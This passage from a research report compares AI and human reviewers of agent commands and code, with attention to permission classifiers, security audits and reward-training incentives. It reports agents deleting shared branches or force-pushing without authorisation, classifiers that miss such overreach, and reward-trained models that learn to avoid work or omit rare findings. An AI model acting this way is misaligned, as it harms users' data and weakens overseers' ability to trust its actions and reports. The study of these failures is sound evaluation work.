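Anthropic supplemented the experiment with real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every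 other severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions involved real work and real damage, which the experiment lacked. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag the two modes at different rates. For example, if each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions if, for instance, they flagged those in which the classifier had stopped a dangerous attempt. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or how many sessions each mode had in total.

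Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on production systems, where a mistake does more damage. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random and count serious harm across all sessions, whether flagged or not.

### Misreading what the user agreed to

Many harmful commands would be acceptable if the user had asked for them. Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it pursues the user's goal by means the user didn't authorise. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

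Auto mode is weaker against overeager actions. For the March evaluation, Anthropic gathered 52 real examples from its employees' sessions. The full system missed 17% of them, or about nine, while the fast filter alone missed 6.6%. A rate based on 52 cases is very uncertain. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, the full system missed 5.7%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, when one user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the classifier treated the request as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change that was worth its side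 effects.

We can't tell from the 52 cases whether people would have done better. Some were included because an employee had refused the action, so human reviewers caught those by definition. Staff or automated checks flagged the others afterwards. In March, Anthropic said that somebody who approves every action carefully would arguably be less protected after switching to auto mode. It described the system as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August it still advised users to check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

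*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether Claude Code's auto mode catches actions the user has not authorised. The team wrote 128 requests for four routine maintenance tasks: deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact targets, the extent of the change or the level of risk unclear. In response, Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and the team checked each one against what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

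Some of these actions never reached the classifier, which accounts for part of the result. But the classifier also did badly on those it saw. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so it separated the two no better than chance. It seems to have reacted to how alarming a command looked. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the miss rate fell from 94.4% when a request concerned a single object to 77.6% when it covered the widest range. In high-risk settings, the false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

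Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The 81% is therefore a poor guide to how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since the test in April. The test does show that the March design gave little protection when a command was dangerous only because the user had meant something else.

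OpenAI has published no results on requests this ambiguous. Auto-review had 90.3% recall on constructed cases, but its recall could well be lower for real overreach, which is often harder to recognise than an example written for a test. If users approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate may also include dangerous requests that both it and the users approved.

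### Harm that the command text does not show

A command can also be exactly what the user asked for and still do damage, because its effect depends on other files. For example, "make clean" usually deletes temporary files that can be regenerated, but a separate file sets what it deletes, and in a badly written project it could delete the source code. Anthropic's rules require the classifier to judge a command's real effects. It can do this when the command runs a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but if the script was already in the project, the classifier isn't given its contents.

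*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness with 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run one of the project's own tools, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file that it should leave alone. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. The difference was nine tasks in a single run, which could be due to chance. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where the danger was more often visible, auto mode reduced harm from 19.7% to 14.8%. The team ran Anthropic's software with models from other companies as both agent and classifier, so the study tested the design of auto mode, not the version that customers use.

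The team then replaced the classifier with its own system, which first runs each command in a sandbox and reports what changed to the approving model. With the same agent and approving model, harm on the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The model could already recognise the damage but had lacked the necessary information, which stricter instructions would not have supplied. In one variant, an approver given the whole conversation without the commands' effects let through less harm, but it also blocked 61.8% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

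A human who sees only the command lacks the same information as the classifier. Developers may know the project or can open the script before they answer, but Wu, Chen and colleagues did not test people. Anthropic has since given its classifier a little more information by showing it whether there are unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them.

### How careful would a person have to be?

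The 13.6% catch rate comes from one group of people under one set of conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much higher rate among people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 11 of which the user's tasks required. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. They may have seen one of the seven as harmless help, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

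This task was easier than answering a coding agent's prompts because each prompt described its action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and the session involved only 18 decisions. Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, and 12 of the 34 still approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet that nobody had asked the assistant to delete.

A second group saw only the actions that a language model had flagged. The model flagged all seven cases of overreach and three of the 11 required actions, and people then approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions that the user needed. A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time, and blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

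The table below collects the catch rates from all these tests. Only two of them measured people.

| Items under review | AI reviewer catches | People catch |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | 89% | 13.6% |
| Everyday overreach (Yan) | 7 of 7 | 59.6% |
| Artificial data leaks (Anthropic, March) | 94.3% | not measured |
| Artificial overreach (Trębacz and colleagues) | 90.3% | not measured |
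| Real overeager actions (Anthropic, March) | 83% | not measured |
| Ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 19% | not measured |

As a simple model, suppose a user recognises every dangerous command they read closely, but reads only some of their prompts closely and approves the rest. Their catch rate then equals the share of prompts they read closely. To match auto mode on clearly dangerous commands, they would have to read about nine prompts in ten closely. They would need to read about five in six to match it on real overeager actions, and fewer than one in five to match it on ambiguous requests.

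It is generous to assume that users recognize every dangerous command they read, especially when the damage is hidden in a script. The assumption is most reasonable for ambiguous requests, because the user knows which branches they meant and the classifier has to guess. Users are most likely to beat the classifier on these requests, and even a fairly inattentive user might do so. But hardly anybody could stay attentive enough to beat auto mode on obvious dangers. Reading 200 prompts a day at eight seconds each would take 27 minutes, and a terminal command usually takes longer to understand than a sentence about a lounge pass.

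Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. People who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%) than people who didn't (43%). This may be partly because heavy users both hear of more incidents and answer more prompts, though the gap remained after the team adjusted for how much people used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

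In the survey, for six of the seven types of action, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally assumes instead that people pay more attention when more is at stake.

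## AI and human performance in code review and security audits

People who approve commands decide in seconds and have dozens of prompts to get through. Code reviewers have more time and more to read, so code review is a fairer test of the pattern in the invented example, where the human catches more of the serious defects. The evidence for that pattern is mixed. AI reviewers miss most flaws that depend on unwritten rules, but some catch a larger share of severe ordinary bugs than of mild ones. Hardly any of the studies had people and models review the same code.

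### Copilot and the textbook flaws

*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2026) reports the worst result for AI review. Amro and Alalfi submitted seven collections of code with known vulnerabilities to GitHub as pull requests for Copilot to review. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments in total, most of them about spelling or minor style issues, and never named a known vulnerability. In WebGoat, a practice application that is insecure on purpose, it reviewed 1,011 files and pointed out one typo. In a test version of the network tool Wireshark, full of memory errors, it reviewed 878 files and made no comments. It came closest in one web application, where it made a few comments about password fields and input sanitization, but only when asked for a second review.

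Copilot corrected spelling but missed SQL injection, which fits the premise that AI reviewers miss serious defects. No human reviewers took part, however, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. Some of the pull requests contained a thousand files, far more than anyone would normally send a colleague at once, and a person would probably miss a lot in them too. Size doesn't fully explain the misses, because Copilot also missed the flaws in three small test cases of nine to eleven files. But it skipped several files in each of those cases and may never have opened the flawed one.

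The study is also out of date, since Amro and Alalfi tested the preview version from early 2025. Even then, Copilot's chat feature could find vulnerabilities in a configuration file that the review feature had skipped as an unsupported type, so the product built around the model caused some of the failure.

Models do much better when asked directly about security. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that an automated theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable, and asked each model to check its own work for vulnerabilities. The models recognised 70 of them (78.7%). The test included no safe code, so it could not measure false alarms.

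### Flaws that break an unwritten rule

Logic vulnerabilities make the better case for the premise. In these, each line of code works as written, but the program lets somebody do something they shouldn't. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines. One function sets how long libvirt waits for a virtual machine to answer. It checks its input, passes the request on and handles errors properly. But unlike comparable functions in libvirt, it never checks whether the caller has read-only access, so a user who should only be able to look at settings can set the wait to zero and disrupt the service.

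A reviewer who reads only this function can't tell that anything is wrong, because the flaw is a missing line and the rule that requires it is implicit in how the rest of the library behaves. With SQL injection, a reviewer can trace a user's input to a database query, but this flaw involves no dangerous input. Changing a timeout looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that it is a privileged operation in libvirt. A model can compensate by flagging every missing check, but most of those flags are wrong, because the project handles the matter elsewhere or its developers have decided it doesn't need the check.

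Armillotta and colleagues tested models on 35 C and C++ projects, each with one known flaw in access control or information exposure. Their system, Antaeus, first ranks the project's functions by how likely they are to matter for security. It then gives the model each high-ranking function, along with the code it calls and a summary of what the program protects and from whom. The model lists the conditions that would make each sensitive operation safe and checks whether the code meets them. Finally, Antaeus discards any warning that applies equally to many similar operations in the project, on the assumption that real flaws are exceptions. This step removed about a quarter of the false alarms and none of the real flaws it had found.

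| Reviewer | Known flaws found in at least one of three runs | Average false alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, exploring the project alone | 7 of 35 | 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, exploring the project alone | 5 of 35 | 410 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, exploring with the ranked list | 13 of 35 | 1,060 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one function at a time without context | 9 of 35 | 2,009 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 inside Antaeus | 20 of 35 | 1,732 |

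The last two rows are the most informative, because the model is the same and the main difference is the information it gets. Context more than doubled the number of flaws found and slightly reduced the false alarms. The number of false alarms is still high, at about 50 per project, although some of those may be real flaws that nobody has reported yet.

Peter Stöckli, a researcher at GitHub's Security Lab, has a more favourable view of models on this kind of flaw. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, he says that models are especially good at finding inconsistencies, such as an access check that is missing in one place but present in similar places. The libvirt flaw is an inconsistency of this kind. The two views are compatible if models can spot the inconsistency once they have both pieces of code, and fail mostly at bringing the pieces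 together. Stöckli's team has its agents list a program's components, entry points and intended uses before they look for flaws, which supplies some of the same context as Antaeus.

In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They rebuilt 132 real vulnerabilities, all disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026, as running applications. In one, the log-management program Graylog, users are supposed to create access tokens only for themselves. The request names the token's owner, but the program checks only whether the requester is allowed to create tokens. A user who enters an administrator's ID gets a token with the administrator's powers, and the response looks the same as for a legitimate request.

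Six AI agents each had two attempts at every application, one with the source code and one without, with limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. An attempt counted only if the agent exploited the flaw. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.1% of all its attempts and 26.5% of those with the source code. Together, the six agents solved 63 of the 132 applications. Raising the limits to an hour and $50 helped little. On ten of the unsolved flaws, the agents, now joined by two newer models, succeeded in 8 of 160 scheduled attempts. This second round did not really test GPT-6 Astra, because its provider's safeguards blocked all 20 of its attempts.

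Yang and colleagues sorted the 1,353 failures in the main test into groups. In the largest group (35%), the agent never identified who should be forbidden to do what. For Opus 4.8, the share was 59%. In the code-hosting program Gitea, for example, GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects but missed that a collaborator with read-only access should not be able to see an unpublished release. It received no credit on the benchmark for the four defects. For this reason, and because exploiting a flaw is harder than flagging it, the success rates probably understate what the same models would catch as reviewers.

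If the missing rule is the obstacle, supplying it should help. *LogicScan* (2026) extracts typical rules from smart contracts already on the blockchain and checks whether a new contract enforces them. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 85.2%. The approach relies on similar contracts needing similar rules, so it may work less well for software with few similar programs to draw on.

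### When nobody wrote the rule down

Sometimes the rule isn't in the code either. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solve two standard sets of short Python exercises. The model could see only some of the tests for each exercise. In 110 cases, the solution passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, then audited these solutions and 150 correct ones, with access to the specification, the visible tests and the code.

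The auditor blocked 10.7% of the defective solutions in a single reading. Over eight readings, it blocked at least once 30.0% of the defective solutions (95% confidence interval 20.0% to 40.7%) and 16.0% of the correct ones. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5, not far above guesswork. The task was hard because the visible tests had already removed the easier defects.

Twenty readings by three models left 57 of the 110 defects unflagged. Two models rated these 57 and agreed that in 44 of them, the specification didn't determine the result that the hidden tests expected, so a careful person would have had the same difficulty. This rating is weak evidence, because no human checked it and one rater was the AI agent that had run the study. Models can still catch some defects of this kind. The raters judged that there were 68 across the whole set, and further readings by more models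 flagged 43 of them at least once.

Dong also found that the limit depended on the instructions and the rule for blocking. Adding one sentence that told the auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of defective solutions it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. False alarms also rose, though that could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked only about 4% of the defective solutions over eight readings, but it raised at least an advisory objection to 59% of them and to 34% of the correct ones. Much of its low recall therefore came from its threshold for blocking, although some of the objections may have been unrelated to the actual defect.

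The GPT-5.6 Terra auditor did far better when it could work out the right answer itself. In a separate test, Dong planted wrong numbers in scientific reports and altered the supporting files to match. Automatic consistency checks caught none of the 25 fabrications because the files agreed. The auditor flagged 23, usually by redoing the calculation from the code.

### Severe bugs that models catch more often

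None of these studies compared severe defects with mild ones, but *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did, and its result goes against the premise. The study traced bugs reported in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that had introduced them, then gave those pull requests to AI reviewers. Each model reviewed the change, then checked it again for bugs it had missed. The table shows how many of the known bugs the models caught.

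| Severity | Bugs | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56 | 45.8% | 48.8% | 23.8% | 16.1% |
| Medium | 105 | 27.0% | 26.0% | 20.3% | 12.7% |
| Low | 13 | 25.6% | 30.8% | 23.1% | 7.7% |

The two stronger models caught a much larger share of the high-severity bugs than of the medium-severity ones. If severity made no difference, gaps this large would turn up less than 2% of the time. The two smaller models showed no clear difference. One plausible explanation is that a bug that breaks a core function is easier to notice than one that gives a slightly wrong result in an unusual case, provided the reviewer can follow the code.

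How much this counts against the premise depends on what "high severity" means. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the labels and was told to use "high" for bugs that break core functions in common situations. None of the 174 bugs is labelled "critical", the label available for crashes of the whole system, data loss and serious security risks, and none has security as its main impact. The benchmark therefore contains few, if any, defects as serious as an exploitable vulnerability or deleted production data.

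Pereira and colleagues also used a model to filter out bugs that a reviewer could not have detected from the code change. This was meant to remove bugs that need outside context, the kind that models missed in the studies of logic vulnerabilities. Even on this easier set, the best reviewers missed more than half of the high-severity bugs.

The benchmark also shows that a reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, caught only 8.1% of them, although the judging models rated 78% of its comments as useful.

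### What a list of discoveries leaves out

AI now finds serious vulnerabilities in software that people have already reviewed, which is another argument against the premise. GitHub's Security Lab is one team using AI this way, and according to Zorz, many of the flaws it finds are ways to bypass a login or an access check. A researcher confirms every report by hand and includes a demonstration of the flaw. The team puts its fix rate at 95%.

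Discoveries like these prove that AI can catch serious flaws that people have missed. But we can't calculate a miss rate from them, because nobody knows how many flaws existed. An audit that finds 20 serious flaws has missed 20% of them if the program contained 25, and 90% if it contained 200, yet the published list would be the same in both cases. The fix rate doesn't show how many flaws were missed either, because it covers only those the team reported.

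A list of this kind also does not show that AI is better than people. It includes only flaws that earlier human reviewers missed, so their recall on it is necessarily zero, and it omits the flaws they caught before release. Anthropic's study of command approval would have had the same gap if the company had published only the commands that auto mode alone blocked, and not those that only the testers refused.

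CR-Bench-v2 has the same bias in favour of AI, because all of its bugs had got past whatever review the projects did before merging. The collections of logic vulnerabilities have a second bias, because they contain only flaws that somebody eventually found and disclosed. An AI reviewer can lose points for missing those flaws but gets none for finding new ones.

### How well people find known flaws

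To measure how often people miss flaws, researchers have to give them code whose flaws are already known. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. The code contained either an SQL injection vulnerability or a missing range check on a number, so that a user could gain something by entering a negative value. The participants didn't know the study was about security. After the first review, the researchers told them the code had a vulnerability and let them look again.

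*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment, in which separate groups reviewed 160 lines of user registration code with or without an instruction to focus on security. The code had two flaws: it wrote passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which has been known to be insecure for years.

| Flaw | Found without a security prompt | Found with one |
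|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Use of MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Passwords in the error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

(In the first two rows, the right-hand column adds the people who found the flaw after the warning to those who had found it before.)

These are high miss rates for short pieces of code with no hidden rules. Familiarity with a flaw made a large difference. The SQL injection and the unchecked number both come from a failure to check input, but SQL injection is a standard textbook example. The one person who found the logged passwords without being prompted worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Many of the others said they had focused on things other than security or didn't know enough to recognise the flaw.

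The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, and specialists may do much better. Two security engineers who piloted the 2022 experiment found both flaws, though two people are too few to estimate a detection rate. An earlier, similar experiment gave 30 paid developers a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, as one would expect if they differed partly in how readily they reported a flaw.

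Comparing these figures with the 78.7% in *Broken by Default* doesn't show that models outperform people, because the code, the flaws and the instructions were all different. Dong cites one study that did compare people and models on the same code, the work behind OpenAI's CriticGPT. In that study, trained models caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported some that didn't exist.

For logic vulnerabilities, there is no comparison between AI and human reviewers. Armillotta and colleagues assume that a human auditor would connect libvirt's missing check with its read-only access rule, but they tested none. Libvirt's own developers, who knew the rule better than any outside auditor, released the function without the check. A person who knows the project may still have an advantage over a model that sees only the code, but nobody has measured how large it is.

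### Serious, unfamiliar and context-dependent flaws

Much of the disagreement about AI reviewers comes from treating three properties as one. A flaw can be serious, it can be of a kind that is rare in the model's training data, and it can depend on information outside the code under review. The examples so far combine these properties in different ways:

| Flaw | Serious? | Familiar kind of flaw? | Visible in the code under review? |
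|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | yes | yes | often |
| Passwords protected with MD5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Graylog's administrator token | yes | yes, but the rule is Graylog's own | only in part |
| Wrong result in an unspecified case | seldom | varies | no |

A defect that is rare in the work under review can be common in a model's training data. Reviewers in Yu and colleagues' data raised no SQL injections, although these are among the best-documented flaws. A model trained on text about thousands of them does not get out of practice at spotting them, as a person may.

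Yang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of familiarity. Their main test removed product names and other identifying details from each application. When they restored the names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%, although the severity of the flaws and the rules they depended on had not changed. For the file-sharing program Copyparty, it rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12. Familiarity can also mislead a model. When one model was given Gitea's name, it spent its time on old, unrelated vulnerabilities.

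The Antaeus experiment similarly shows the effect of context. From the same set of flaws, the same model found 9 without information from the rest of the project and 20 with it. Models can also need context to find flaws that don't involve business rules. *SecureReviewer* (2025) acknowledges that its model, which was trained for security review, may miss code that reads past the end of an array, a well-known kind of flaw, if another file determines the array's size.

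No study has isolated the effect of severity. In CR-Bench-v2, the high-severity bugs may have been easier to spot than the others. There is no obvious reason why severity itself should make a flaw harder for a model to detect, since the damage depends largely on where the software runs and what it protects. The premise that AI reviewers miss rare serious defects is most plausible for serious flaws that also depend on context, such as authorization errors.

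A single recall figure for serious flaws can mislead in the same way as an overall average. A reviewer that catches 90% of injection flaws and 20% of access-control flaws scores 55% on an even mix of the two. For a company whose main risk is an access-control flaw that lets one customer see another's data, the relevant figure is 20%.

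## How training for rater approval can suppress rare findings

A reviewer can detect a flaw and still not report it. In Dong's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected to many faulty programs that it did not block. Instructions, a high threshold or training can cause this. Rater approval is a favourable judgement by the person who sees a review, given as a rating, a reaction or an accepted comment. Companies that build AI reviewers collect a great deal of it, which makes it tempting to train on. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

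The trouble is that raters can reward only the findings they recognise as correct, and they seldom notice what a review left out.

### When reporting a finding pays

Suppose a reviewer has a possible finding that is real with probability *p*. If it is real, the rater recognises this with probability *q*. For now, assume the rater rejects every false finding. The reviewer receives a reward of *a* for an accepted finding, a penalty of *b* for a rejected one, and nothing for staying silent.

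The rater accepts the finding only if it is real and they recognise it, which has probability pq. The expected reward for reporting is therefore:

a × pq − b × (1 − pq) = (a + b)pq − b

Reporting beats silence when this is above zero:

p > b ÷ ((a + b)q)

With a perfect rater, q is 1, and reporting a finding increases expected reward only if the reviewer's confidence in it is above b ÷ (a + b). An imperfect rater raises this threshold, because the reviewer is also penalised for true findings that the rater fails to recognise. The table shows how confident the reviewer must be.

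| Chance that the rater recognises a real finding (q) | Bar when a = b | Bar when a = 3b |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | never pays | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | never pays | 0.83 |
| 0.25 or less | never pays | never pays |

An AI reviewer might be 90% sure that an access check is missing, in a project where only half of raters would see why the check matters. With a = b = 1, reporting it has an expected reward of −0.10. Reporting an ordinary bug that the reviewer is only 60% sure of, but that 95% of raters would recognise, has an expected reward of +0.14. Training on these rewards would teach the reviewer to report the doubtful ordinary bug and omit the likely security hole.

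Subtle serious flaws, such as the missing check in libvirt, probably have a low q. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz described writing code and getting several comments from the reviewer that seemed wrong until an hour of digging showed they were right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge comments on other people's code also found it very hard to tell which comments were correct.

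Rarity makes the problem worse by lowering p, because the same evidence is less convincing when a flaw is uncommon. It also means a reviewer loses little reward in training by staying silent. If a kind of flaw accounts for a thousandth of the available rewards, a reviewer that stops reporting it loses about a thousandth of its total.

Raters could give larger rewards for serious findings, so the reviewer would need less certainty to report one. If the reward for a recognised finding is nine times the penalty for an unrecognised one (a = 9b), a finding that raters recognise 30% of the time is worth reporting once the reviewer is 33% sure it is real. But the reviewer gets the larger reward only when the rater recognises the finding, so it doesn't help with flaws that raters never recognise.

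Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a reward of this shape to train its code-completion model on whether users accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The model then does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users lost few suggestions they would have accepted. That is a good result for code completion, where users generally know what they were about to type, but a developer reading a security finding may not know whether it is right.

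### When inventing a finding pays

Real raters also accept some false findings. If they accept a false finding with probability s, the chance of acceptance becomes pq + (1 − p)s, and reporting increases the expected reward when this exceeds b ÷ (a + b). For an invented finding, p is zero, so inventing one increases the expected reward when s exceeds b ÷ (a + b). Raters would have to accept more than half of invented findings for this to happen if a = b, but only a little over a quarter with Cursor's rewards.

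The two effects can occur together. Suppose that a = b, and that raters accept 60% of plausible false findings but only 40% of subtle true ones. The reviewer then gets more reward, on average, for inventing a plausible flaw than for reporting a subtle one it is certain is real. A reviewer trained this way could write long reviews with many findings and still omit the ones that matter most.

The model is much simpler than real training. Training makes outputs that earned more reward more likely, without calculating p and q, and it may stop well short of the best strategy. In practice, raters also score whole reviews, so one obscure but correct comment may lower the score only slightly.

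### Training runs that rewarded caution

Cursor had a version of this problem with Composer, a coding agent that it trains on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. Cursor had earlier been discarding training examples with broken tool calls, which similarly taught Composer to produce a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task.

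Composer writes code rather than reviewing it, but its incentive was the same as in the model because it was not penalized for doing nothing. Cursor caught the problem because it affected a large share of Composer's work. If a code reviewer stopped reporting a flaw that accounts for one comment in a thousand, its comment rate would fall by 0.1%, and nobody would notice.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to criticise another model's answers to maths problems. The other model then revised its answers. When the critic's reward depended on whether the revised answer was correct, or on how much it improved on the original, the critic became too conservative and led the other model to keep wrong answers. A third reward gave 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right one. It made the critic too aggressive, which led the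 other model to abandon correct answers. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

The remedy was to first reward the critic just for judging the original answer correctly, then keep part of that reward while training it to give useful advice. Both skills then improved. No people rated these critiques, so the experiment shows how much the form of a reward matters but doesn't test the effect of human approval. The remedy also needs a known right answer, and most code changes, unlike maths problems, don't have one.

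### CriticGPT and seeded bugs

One way to get known answers for code is to plant the bugs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this at OpenAI to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that points out problems in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT is old by now, but it remains an unusually detailed public account of training a code reviewer on human ratings. The training worked as follows:

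1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractors ranked three AI-written critiques together with their own description of the bug. They also rated whether each critique caught the bug, missed other severe problems, nitpicked or reported a problem that didn't exist.
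3. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on it.

Among the reasons McAleese and colleagues give for seeding bugs are that raters may not notice an important problem that a critique missed, and that they may struggle to check obscure claims. Both reasons fit the model. A rater who already knows about the bug will recognise a correct finding, which raises q, and can also mark down a critique that leaves it out. Suppose the rater charges m for a real defect that the reviewer passed over, and notices such misses with probability v. Silence now has an expected cost of pvm, and the condition for reporting becomes:

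p > b ÷ ((a + b)q + vm)

Suppose the reward for an accepted finding (a), the penalty for a rejected one (b) and the penalty for a noticed miss (m) all equal 1. If the rater recognises half of real findings (q = 0.5) and notices no misses (v = 0), the reviewer gains nothing by reporting a finding, even when it is certain the finding is real. If seeding known defects raises both q and v to 0.95, reporting has a higher expected reward than staying silent once the reviewer is about 35% sure.

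In OpenAI's experiments, deliberately adding bugs to the training code helped. Critics trained only on unmodified code were much worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs, according to an automated evaluation. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed with each other less when they had no known bug to refer to.

Contractors preferred the finished CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on seeded bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. The human critics were experienced contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The 63% does not show how CriticGPT handles flaws that people overlook, because a human rater had already caught all of the naturally occurring bugs. These bugs were also less severe on average than the seeded ones, and easier to find.

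On naturally occurring bugs, the version of CriticGPT trained with reinforcement learning alone could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, meaning that it more often left out a clear and severe problem. McAleese and colleagues give two reasons. CriticGPT made fewer claims, although a larger share of them were right, and it had received less training than ChatGPT. It had higher precision and higher recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so training on ratings did not reduce recall overall in the fairest comparison available.

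The finished CriticGPT recovered the lost coverage by adding a search step. It generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and selected among them using the reward model's score plus a bonus for each problem highlighted. The bonus partly makes up for the fact that a critique is neither rewarded nor penalized for leaving a problem out. A larger bonus made critiques more complete but also led to more false or trivial complaints.

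The best evidence on rare flaws is a remark in the paper's appendix that the version trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the seeded bugs. So training on ratings suppressed rare findings in at least one system. The paper doesn't list the omitted types or say how serious they were. "Rare" here means rare in the training data, which a company can change by seeding other bugs. It is only an inference that the omitted errors included dangerous ones, or that the model omitted them because raters failed to recognise them.

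CriticGPT also suggests that q is not hopelessly low. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and some contractors may have agreed only because the critique was persuasive. Still, people can evidently recognise some faults that they would not have found without help.

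### OpenAI's value formula

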